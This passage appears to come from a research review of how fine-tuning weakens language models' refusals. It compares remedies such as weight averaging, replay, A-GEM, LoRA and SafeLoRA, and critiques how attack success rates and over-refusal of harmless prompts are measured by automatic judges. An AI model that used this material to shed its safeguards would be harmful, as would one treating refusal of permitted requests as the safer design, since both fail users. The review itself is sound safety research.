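### What can training change?

Much of the conflict in these studies came from how the models were trained. Different data reduced the needless advice about therapy, a different reward reduced bare refusals, and better ways of combining gradients improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. The conflict over the chemicals question would remain even with perfect training, because the model lacks information about the person asking and people disagree about which risks are acceptable.

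*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy problem that shows how much a model's score can drop when it doesn't know which of two goals applies. The model answers with a number *y* between 0 and 1. One goal scores the answer as 1 − *y*², which is highest at 0, and the other as 1 − (1 − *y*)², which is highest at 1. Without knowing which goal applies, the model's best single answer is 0.5, which scores 0.75 under either goal. If it knew the goal, it could score 1.

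The model can recover some of the difference by producing two varied answers, with the better one chosen according to the relevant goal. The best such strategy scores about 0.83 on average. This works well when users differ only in taste. But a malicious user making a dangerous request would choose the more useful answer, so the developer needs information that the user can't easily fake.

None of this explains why a model refuses less after training on maths problems or ordinary summaries. Solving a school equation is both helpful and harmless, whoever asks. The overlap term in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs* counts prompts that have different answers in the task data and the safety data. For a dataset of maths problems or ordinary summaries, that term is zero.

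The harmful requests used to test refusals are also mostly unambiguous. Few honest people send requests like those in AdvBench, so Llama-2-7b-Chat was not helping more honest users when it began to comply with them after training on Dolly.

Bai and colleagues describe the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as "relatively unique". Large preference models trained on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness data together did as well as models trained only on summarisation or only on helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness also made their larger code models better at programming, though it made smaller ones worse.

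In these experiments, the models learned the skill before safety or alongside it, whereas fine-tuning adds the skill afterwards. The results suggest that a large enough model can have both the skill and safety, but they do not suggest that ordinary fine-tuning will preserve refusals. If a model loses its refusals while learning maths, the likely causes are the training steps, the path training takes, the data or a lack of capacity.

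Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in some customers' data. A security company that fine-tunes a model on full answers about software vulnerabilities wants the model to comply with some requests it used to refuse, and intruders send some of the same requests. A higher ASR on hacking prompts may then be partly a result of what the company asked for, but a higher ASR on requests for bomb-making directions would not be.

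## Which changes to training preserve refusals, and at what cost?

If training on school equations makes a model refuse less, a change to the training should be able to prevent it. Researchers have tried many such changes, and each one also tests an explanation for the loss. If capping large updates preserves refusals, large updates probably caused the loss. If a model keeps its refusals and learns the task just as well, the loss was not an inherent trade-off, whatever caused it. But most remedies change several things at once, which makes the cause harder to identify.

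### Averaging the weights

The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, a running average in which older values count for less and less. After each training step they compute

θ<sub>EMA,t</sub> = η θ<sub>EMA,t−1</sub> + (1 − η) θ<sub>t</sub>,

where θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the newest weights and η for the share that the old average keeps. If a weight's average is 0.50 and its newest value is 0.54, an η of 0.25 gives a new average of 0.53.

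With EMA, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ASR of 2.70% after training on Dolly and 3.08% after Alpaca, compared with 4.62% and 8.08% under the best ordinary settings. Its MT-Bench scores were 4.33 and 5.38, against 4.46 and 4.98 with the default settings. EMA also caused little over-refusal in Llama. After training on Dolly, the model answered almost as many of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts as with the default settings. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did about as well, with its ASR falling from 63.46% to 3.08%.

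Kim and colleagues attribute the preserved refusals to a smoother training path that stays close to the original weights. It is hard to see how the formula would produce such a path, and their descriptions of the method fit at least three different procedures.

A passive average tracks the weights without changing how the model trains. It lags the newest weights by η/(1 − η) steps, which is a third of a step when η is 0.25. An epoch on Dolly takes 900 steps, so the averaged model would be almost identical to the newest one. The original weights' share of the average would also fall to about a millionth after ten steps.

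If each step instead starts from the average, a step that would have moved a weight by *u* moves it by 0.75*u*. This is the same as cutting the learning rate by 25% for plain gradient descent, and also for AdamW, because the averaging scales the step after AdamW has computed it.

The third possibility is that every step pulls the weights a quarter of the way back to the original model. If all steps have length *u* and point the same way, the distance *d* from the original model settles where *d* = 0.75(*d* + *u*), so *d* = 3*u*. The model would never get more than three step lengths from the original, however long it trained.

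This table sets the reported results on Dolly beside what each procedure would do.

| η | ASR | MT-Bench | Lag of a passive average | Learning rate if fed back | Greatest distance if pulled to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 15.96% | 4.46 | none | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | no limit |
| 0.01 | 10.19% | 4.00 | 0.01 steps | 1.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 99 steps |
| 0.25 | 2.70% | 4.33 | 0.33 steps | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 steps |
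| 0.4 | 0% | 3.29 | 0.67 steps | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 steps |

Setting η to 0.01 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by almost six percentage points. A lag of a hundredth of a step or a 1% lower learning rate could hardly have done that. A pull towards the original weights could have, because it would keep the model within 99 steps' distance of them instead of letting it move for 900 steps.

The pull towards the original model also fits another of their tests, in which averaging every five steps instead of every step raised the ASR from 2.70% to 12.12%. Pulling only every five steps would let the model get 15 steps away from the original instead of three. If the low ASR came from shortening the total movement, it should have stayed low in this test, because feeding the average back every five steps would still shorten that movement by about a quarter.

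But a pull toward the untouched Llama doesn't fit the MT-Bench scores. With an η of 0.4, the model would have stayed within 1.5 steps of the untouched Llama, so it should have scored about as well. Instead it scored 3.29, while the untouched Llama appears to score higher than all the fine-tuned versions. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high η interferes with learning the new task, but learning less from Dolly would not explain a score so far below the original's.

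None of the three procedures accounts for all the numbers, and the paper links to no code that would show which one was used. It also gives two values for the main setting, η. The description of the experiments fixes it at 0.1, but the ablation lists the 2.70% result under 0.25. EMA may well preserve refusals, but these results are weak evidence that it does so by making training steadier. If the method pulls the model back towards its starting weights, the results mainly show that a model keeps its refusals when fine-tuning barely changes it.

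### Simpler remedies on the same data

Kim and colleagues compared EMA with several older methods on Llama-2-7b-Chat. The last column shows the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that the Dolly-trained model answered.

| Method | Needs safety examples | ASR, Dolly | MT-Bench, Dolly | ASR, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | no | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 | 80.48% |
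| L2 regularisation | no | 14.42% | 3.81 | 18.46% | 4.13 | not given |
| Gradient clipping | no | 9.62% | not given | not given | not given | 73.33% |
| LoRA | no | 3.72% | not given | not given | not given | 73.33% |
| EMA | no | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 | 80.00% |
| Replay | yes | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 | not given |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 | 67.62% |

L2 regularisation penalises the squared distance the weights move. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it barely lowered the ASR on Dolly and did not change it on Alpaca. The penalty did affect the models, since their MT-Bench scores fell by more than half a point. These results suggest that the direction of movement matters as well as the distance, because if only distance mattered, a strong enough penalty should have preserved refusals. However, Kim and colleagues don't report how strong the penalty was, so a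 heavier one might have worked.

Clipping is the most direct test of the effect of large updates, and it lowered the attack success rate about half as much as LoRA did. But LoRA also limits which changes training can make to the model, so its success doesn't identify a single cause. With either method, the model answered 15 fewer of the 210 harmless prompts.

Replay mixes safety examples into the new data. A-GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, uses them to correct each step instead. It compares the task's gradient *g* with the gradient *s* of the loss on stored refusals. If their dot product is negative, a step on the task would raise the refusal loss, and A-GEM replaces *g* with

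*g* − (*g*·*s* / ‖*s*‖²) *s*.

Suppose *g* is (3, −2) and *s* is (1, 2). Their dot product is −1 and ‖*s*‖² is 5, so the corrected gradient is (3.2, −1.6). Its dot product with *s* is zero, so a small step along it leaves the refusal loss almost unchanged.

A-GEM had the lowest ASR on both datasets, as one would expect if gradient conflict with refusals causes much of the safety loss. However, the correction in the example adds (0.2, 0.4) to the gradient, a fifth of *s*, so the corrected step includes a little ordinary training on refusals. Some of A-GEM's success may therefore come from relearning refusals. A-GEM also led to 27 fewer harmless prompts being answered than default training did, the largest drop of any method.

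### Can a model learn a skill and keep its refusals?

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used tasks with right and wrong answers to measure how much a remedy hinders learning a new skill, which the Dolly and Alpaca experiments can't show. They treated the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning one task makes a model lose an earlier one, and borrowed remedies from research on that problem.

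They first aligned a pretrained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 GSM8K maths problems or 10,000 programming examples. Every run used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | What it keeps from the aligned model | ASR after maths | Maths accuracy | ASR after code | Code accuracy |
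|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| A-GEM | safety examples, to correct gradients | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | safety examples and the model's scores on them | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Learning without forgetting | the model's activations on the new task | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | each weight's importance for refusals | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

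After training on code, the A-GEM model was as accurate as the plainly fine-tuned model, and its ASR was 0.4% rather than 46.4%. Plain fine-tuning therefore lost refusals without gaining any accuracy over A-GEM. In maths, A-GEM lowered ASR by 65 percentage points compared with plain fine-tuning, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 test problems. A gap that small could be due to chance, but every protective method scored below plain fine-tuning in maths, so these methods may slightly reduce maths accuracy.

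A-GEM preserved refusals without smaller steps or larger batches, so unstable optimisation can't be the whole explanation for the loss here. More stable training might also have preserved many of them, but Alssum and colleagues did not vary the learning rate. They also don't report the aligned model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so it is unclear what share of the improvement from fine-tuning each method kept.

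Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher information to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for refusals. This fits the idea that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions, but the method still left an ASR of 44.8% after fine-tuning on maths and reduced code accuracy by more than half, possibly because it scores each weight separately. If refusals depend on the sum *a* + *b*, raising *a* by 0.1 and lowering *b* by 0.1 leaves refusals intact, but the penalty is the same as for raising both by 0.1. The method would then restrict harmless changes as much as harmful ones.

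Learning without forgetting needs no safety examples. It trains the model on the new task while keeping its last-layer activations on that task close to those of the aligned model. Its low ASR suggests that much of the safety loss comes from changes the task doesn't require. However, the model also had the lowest maths accuracy in the table, so it may have learned less of the task.

Another drawback of replay is that the model refused more harmless prompts. When 10% of the maths data consisted of harmful examples, dark experience replay kept the ASR at 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning and 3.0% with learning without forgetting. Without the aligned model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether replay made the model stricter or preserved its existing strictness. The method doesn't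 need many safety examples, since cutting them from 250 to 50 raised the ASR only slightly, to 3.5%.

### LoRA protects less as training gets longer

The plain run in that study lost most of its refusals even though it used LoRA, whereas LoRA preserved nearly all of them in the 100-example runs of Guo and colleagues. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues repeated their comparison with 5,000 Alpaca examples and added adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM).

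At each step, ASAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the training loss most, scaling the shift to the size of each weight. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss.

| Model | Method | ASR, 100 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
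|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All weights, ASAM | 63.3% | 59.6% | 68.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All weights | 63.6% | 69.7% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All weights, ASAM | 32.7% | 73.3% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

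LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on both measures in every comparison, after 100 examples as well as after 5,000.

With 5,000 examples, LoRA's protection weakened sharply in Llama but only a little in Qwen. Llama's attack success rate reached 44.8%, while its MMLU score was only three points below the original. This looks more like the selective fragility of a safety basin than damage to the whole model.

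Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to drift that accumulates over a long run. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples took about 785 steps, while the run on 100 examples took 20. That difference is consistent with damage that grows with training time, whether the cause is a curved path or a direct overlap with refusals. But they used only one LoRA learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a lower one might have preserved refusals at 5,000 examples too.

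The same gap limits what the comparison shows about training all the weights. Guo and colleagues did that only at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where 25 steps lowered Llama's MMLU score by 14 points. Joshi and colleagues avoided a drop in the average score on other tests by training the same model at 1 × 10⁻⁵, so full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have come much closer to LoRA. These results show that one full fine-tuning recipe was poor, but not how much of LoRA's advantage a better recipe would remove.

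ASAM helped preserve Qwen's refusals more than Llama's at 100 examples, but did little for either model at 5,000. Because ASAM flattens the loss on Alpaca and may not flatten the loss on refusals, its failure at 5,000 examples is only weak evidence against the idea that sharpness makes refusals fragile.

### Restricting the direction of the update

If changes along a few directions in the weights cause most of the safety loss, a developer could block those changes and allow the rest. Yang and colleagues tried this by penalising changes at right angles to the alignment direction, which is the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned version. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat to sort news stories by subject, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The penalised model gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 17.6% for ordinary LoRA training,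 and both models classified 84.3% of the stories correctly. With purely benign data the difference was smaller, at 1.6% with the penalty and 2.4% without it.

As a check, they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead of movement outside it, and this did not make the model safer. They conclude that direction is what matters, but the two tests could have come out this way even if only distance mattered. If the method treats alignment as a single direction in a space with billions of dimensions, penalising everything outside it is almost the same as penalising all movement, while penalising movement along it restrains almost nothing. Repeating both tests with a random direction, at the same penalty strength, would help to settle this.

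SafeLoRA uses the same weight difference after training. In each layer, it compares the LoRA update with its projection onto the directions that alignment changed, and replaces the update with the projection if the two differ too much. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured how this affects task accuracy and safety. They tried several LoRA ranks, choices of layers and numbers of epochs, then selected the most accurate LoRA model, the most accurate SafeLoRA model and the safest SafeLoRA model. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of 1,840 harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

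| Model and task | Before | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 44.4% / 6.8% | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

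For Llama in maths, the most accurate SafeLoRA model cut unsafe answers by more than half and lost less than a point of accuracy. The safest model reduced unsafe answers by another 0.7 points but lost 18 more points of accuracy, almost all that the model had gained. The loss of accuracy can therefore be small or large depending on which version a developer picks. In science, the most accurate SafeLoRA models were both less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA models.

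The results for ordinary LoRA may matter more to the dispute than those for SafeLoRA. Llama gained 26 points in science while its unsafe answers fell from 5.1% to 3.6%, and Qwen gained 32 points in maths with almost no change in safety. Part of the gain may come from formatting, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues extracted answers with a program and warn that small differences in layout could lead them to underestimate a model's accuracy. Still, both models improved substantially on the customer's task with little or no measured loss of safety, even though the researchers had chosen the LoRA models for accuracy alone.

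### Learning from the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing a number with the correct solution. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this difference protects refusals. The training maximises

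E[*f*(x, Y)] − β D<sub>KL</sub>(π | π<sub>ref</sub>),

where *f* is 1 for a correct answer Y to the prompt x and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises the new model π for giving answers with different probabilities from the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

They prove that the best solution is to multiply the original probability of each way of answering by exp(*g*/β), where *g* is its chance of earning the reward, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05. A maths checker rewards neither response, so both get the same factor and the probabilities don't change. If a badly designed checker rewarded compliance half the time and β were 0.1, compliance would get a factor of about 148, and its probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.89.

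Cho and colleagues conclude that safety stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent. They also give a worst-case limit on how much the probability of a safe answer can change, but it can be too loose to help. In one bad example the limit is 3.8, even though no probability can change by more than 1.

A larger gap between the theorem and real training is that the theorem describes the ideal response to each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Maths training includes no harmful requests, so neither the reward nor the penalty directly controls how the model answers them. The proof therefore leaves out the side effects that break refusals in ordinary fine-tuning, much as Chen and colleagues did by assuming that one setting of the weights could give every desired answer.

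Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. They report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths or code maintained or improved safety, while models trained by imitation became more harmful. But other groups had trained both imitation models, OpenThinker and s1.1-32B, using their own data and settings. The RLVR model they were compared with was trained on GSM8K, whose grade-school maths problems may be too easy to teach a model of that size much. Some of the smaller RLVR models also started from versions without instruction training, which refused less often to begin with and so had less safety to lose.

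The result does agree with *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, where models trained on their own answers lost far less safety. In both cases, the model learned from text it was already likely to produce, so it may have needed to change less. To test the effect of RLVR itself, researchers could train the same model on the same problems with both methods, stop both runs at the same accuracy, and compare refusals.

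### Adding safety after the skill

Some developers instead train a model to reason first, which often weakens its refusals, and then train it to refuse. This second step can reduce its reasoning ability, a loss sometimes called the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that the loss depends heavily on how developers train the model to refuse.

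In one study, three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights were trained on harmful requests paired with refusals. Training all the weights made the models much safer but worse at maths, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops in some tests and improvements in others. Even LoRA of rank 1, the most restricted kind, was enough to achieve this. Most of the loss in reasoning from full training was therefore not necessary for the gain in safety.

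In a simplified linear model, they show that the damage to the old ability is roughly proportional to

(LoRA rank − rank the new task needs) / dimension of the old ability.

Here, an ability's dimension is the number of independent directions it uses. If refusing needs rank 1 and a developer uses rank 8, the excess is 7. With that excess, an old ability with 70 dimensions would degrade ten times as much as one with 700. On this account, LoRA works because refusing is simple and reasoning is complex, so its advantage should shrink when the old ability is simpler.

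LoRA no longer helped when an ordinary chat model received the same safety training, where the old ability was following instructions. Sun and colleagues had a similar result with two stages of safety training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 67.3 to 43.3 when they trained all the weights, and to 16.8 with LoRA. With their own method, which adjusts the safety gradients, it fell only to 57.7. In one of their comparisons, the method lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while training with general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

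Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against applying their result to fine-tuning an already aligned model, where the simple behaviour is the one to preserve and the new skill may need many directions. They also trained only on refusals and tested safety only on harmful requests, so a model that had begun to refuse anything suspicious would have scored just as well. The experiments do show that models of this size can reason well and still reliably refuse plainly harmful requests.

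## Are the safety measurements good enough to decide?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one kind of test, in which a fine-tuned model answers a few hundred harmful prompts and a program or another model decides which answers are unsafe. Several teams have examined this procedure. It is good enough to detect a collapse, such as a rise in attack success rate (ASR) from 6% to 75%, but it is much less reliable for gaps of a few points, and several arguments about remedies and trade-offs depend on gaps of that size.

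### Choosing settings by the task

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who found that SafeLoRA's drawbacks vary by task, object to how researchers usually choose training settings. The experiments for two well-known defences, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, differed in the layers trained, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful prompts and the judge. They argue that before comparing safety, researchers should do what real developers do, which is to try several settings and keep the model that does best on the task. Otherwise a model may look safe because it has learned little, or unsafe because it was tested at a stage of training where no developer would have stopped.

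They fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Four of their five datasets have answers that a program can check: GSM8K (school maths), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (school science questions answered with one letter) and BoolQ (questions answered "True" or "False"). The fifth was Alpaca. For each model and dataset, they tried LoRA ranks of 16 and 64, applied either to two kinds of attention weights or to all the linear layers. They tested each model after each of five epochs, which makes 400 fine-tuned models.

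The 1,840 harmful prompts came from four sets. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) supplied 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. Another 700 came from the evaluation set of BeaverTails, and 200 from XSTest. The last 500 were BeaverTails prompts that GPT-4o had classified as plainly harmful. Llama Guard 3 then labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the SORRY-Bench judge model classified whether the reply complied with the request.

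### Harm rose, then fell

Harmfulness, as measured by Llama Guard, generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then declined. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they started. Qwen3-4B, which started with a high harmfulness rate of 27%, ended safer than before, and only the small Llama became more harmful on average. Accuracy kept rising for nearly all models and tasks, so a developer choosing a checkpoint by accuracy would usually have picked the one from the last epoch, when much of the harmfulness had gone.

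The later models were both more accurate and less harmful than the earlier ones, so the harm seen after one or two epochs was not necessary for accuracy. This counts against an inherent trade-off, although one could still exist at skill levels that these models never reached.

Unstable optimisation fits the pattern best. The learning rate rose to 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the first quarter of an epoch and then fell steadily towards zero, so the last epoch's average rate was about a tenth of the peak. Large early steps could have made the weights swing widely, and smaller later steps could have let them settle inside the safety basin. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only one learning rate and one schedule, so they had no run with smaller steps for comparison.

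The curved-path theory predicts an early rise but makes no prediction about what follows. Gradient conflict can explain why the damage stops growing, since the gradients of the training examples shrink as the model learns them, but it does not explain why the refusals return.

The recovery might also be partly illusory if longer training made the models worse at answering any prompt, which Qi and colleagues suspected had happened to their own models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet clear.

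*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which shares three authors with Vishnubhotla's paper, reports no recovery, with harmfulness rising or staying level over five epochs. That team used a tenth of the learning rate, but it also used the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures compliance. Both papers tested the small Llama, and in the later one its compliance rose overall from the first epoch to the fifth while its harmfulness fell. For that model, at least, the choice of judge could explain the disagreement.

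Guo and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for five epochs at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and its attack success rate (ASR) was 44.8% after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. However, their LoRA settings scaled the update by twice as much, and they used different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4o mini. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the way safety was measured.

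### When the reply is a single letter

This table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard marked unsafe, before fine-tuning and for the most accurate LoRA model on each task.

| Model | Before | Maths | Science10k | BoolQ | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 48.7% |
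| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 35.8% |

Qwen3-8B appeared to lose 29 points of safety while gaining under five points of accuracy on ARC. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies, they found that models trained to answer with one letter or one word had begun to answer everything that way, including harmful requests. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe. In one case, a user claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. The BoolQ-trained Llama replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard counted that as a harmful answer.

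A model that answers a harmful prompt with only the letter "C" has lost the ability to hold a conversation, but its answer doesn't help anyone commit murder. Counting refusal phrases would also wrongly count the answer as unsafe, because "C" contains no apology. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text a low probability. They also suggest rewriting the harmful prompts in the format of the task, since a model that answers only in letters could still pick a dangerous option from a list.

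### Refusing and being harmless

The two judges measured different things even for fluent replies. On models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some replies complied with a request without containing anything Llama Guard classified as dangerous. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* gives an example of how this can happen, in which a user asked for insults to use on a relative over politics and a fine-tuned Llama answered with a gloomy prediction about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted this as compliance, while a toxicity detector scored it 0.04 out of 1.

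The two scores agreed more closely for larger models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that small models write less coherent replies, which confuse the judges.

The choice of prompts could change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful. By the end of its training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more harmful on the plainly harmful BeaverTails prompts. Llama Guard judged the responses to both sets. SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal and medical advice, which many aligned models answer, so the maths-trained model may have become less willing to answer borderline requests and more willing to answer clearly harmful ones. If so, the BeaverTails result is the better measure of lost refusals. However, those prompts were selected imperfectly, using GPT-4o's classifications. The team checked 100 of these by hand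 and agreed with 78.

### Counting refusal phrases

Xie and colleagues measured how well automatic judges agree with people, using thousands of replies they had labelled by hand. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Matching refusal phrases scored 0.37, GPT-4o 0.79 and their own fine-tuned judge 0.81. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of the judge above, scored 0.39, partly because it flags dangerous content, while the human labels recorded whether the reply complied with the request.

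Newer judges are better but still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The most accurate judge counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. At the higher rate, a model that never helped an attacker would appear to have an attack success rate of 5.8%. Plain refusals are probably easier to classify than the replies in those sets, so the error in fine-tuning studies may be smaller.

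Safety judges can also flag similar shares of replies but disagree about which ones. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of replies, but agreement (kappa) between pairs of judges was only 0.47 to 0.66.

These problems affect the main evidence for unstable optimisation. Kim and colleagues counted a reply as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "As an", "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal". A guide to tax fraud would therefore count as safe if it mentioned that fraud is illegal. The method can also count a safe reply as unsafe. One reply that they present as a successful refusal begins "You can't create and distribute fake news", but the text they print contains none of the listed phrases.

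GPT-4o's grades, from 1 (safe) to 5, allow a comparison.

| Data | Training | ASR by refusal phrases | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default | 15.96% | 1.594 |
| Dolly | Replay | 4.81% | 1.421 |
| Dolly | Best settings | 4.62% | 1.338 |
| Dolly | EMA | 2.70% | 1.024 |
| Alpaca | Default | 18.46% | 1.634 |
| Alpaca | Replay | 9.81% | 1.552 |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 8.08% | 1.340 |
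| Alpaca | EMA | 3.08% | 1.052 |

The methods rank in the same order on both measures and both datasets, so the claim that better settings reduce harm still holds, but the size of the reduction depends on the measure. The best settings removed 71% of the harm on Dolly and 56% on Alpaca when harm is measured by refusal phrases, but 43% and 46% when it is measured by how far the average grade lies above 1. The last two shares would be somewhat larger if the untouched Llama scored a little above 1, but Kim and colleagues don't give its grade.

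Replay loses most of its apparent benefit when safety is measured by harm grades instead of refusal phrases. On Dolly, it looked almost as good as the best settings when measured by refusal phrases, but harm grades show that it removed only 29% of the harm there and 13% on Alpaca. EMA looks better when measured by harm grades than by refusal phrases, which strengthens the evidence that it preserves refusals but doesn't explain how.

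If GPT-4o graded the same 520 replies, phrase matching also missed some bad ones. With the best settings on Dolly, 24 replies contained no refusal phrase. Even if all 24 had received the worst grade of 5, they would have raised the average from 1 by only 24 × 4/520 ≈ 0.18, but the average was 1.338. At least 20 replies counted as refusals must therefore have had a grade above 1. Many may have been only slightly bad, since a grade of 2 covers general information with a warning. For EMA, phrase matching made the opposite error. It counted 14 replies as successful attacks, but with an average of 1.024, at most 12 can have had a grade above 1.

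Kim's result also depends on the test. When prompted with passages likely to turn toxic, Llama did slightly worse with the best settings than with the default ones (6.37% against 5.66%), though Qwen and Phi-3 did better.

### Running the same experiment twice

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's reply. At zero, the model picks the most likely next word each time, and higher values let it choose less likely ones. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) across the runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the labels changed across seeds, because of small differences in computation and the judge's labelling errors.

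Much of this variation cancels out in an average. Suppose the model complies half the time on 100 of the 520 prompts. The number of successful attacks would typically vary by about five, or one percentage point. That could blur the difference between the 14 successful attacks with EMA and the 24 under the best settings, but it could not produce the fall from 83 to 24 between the default and the best settings.

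A small test can make a difference of a few replies look large. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports final refusal rates of 20% and 40% for two runs of the same defence. The test had ten prompts, so the runs differed by two refusals.

Repeating the fine-tuning adds a larger source of variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, five times each with different seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of SORRY-Bench requests after one run on Dolly and 82% after another with the same settings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team testing only one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no visible effect on Mistral. Results from repeated tests of a single model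 also varied more after fine-tuning.

Still, all the fine-tuned versions of these two models were substantially more harmful than the originals, so the basic finding holds. GPT-4o mini, however, became safer on average after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards. If so, tests of such models measure the effect of those safeguards as well as that of the data.

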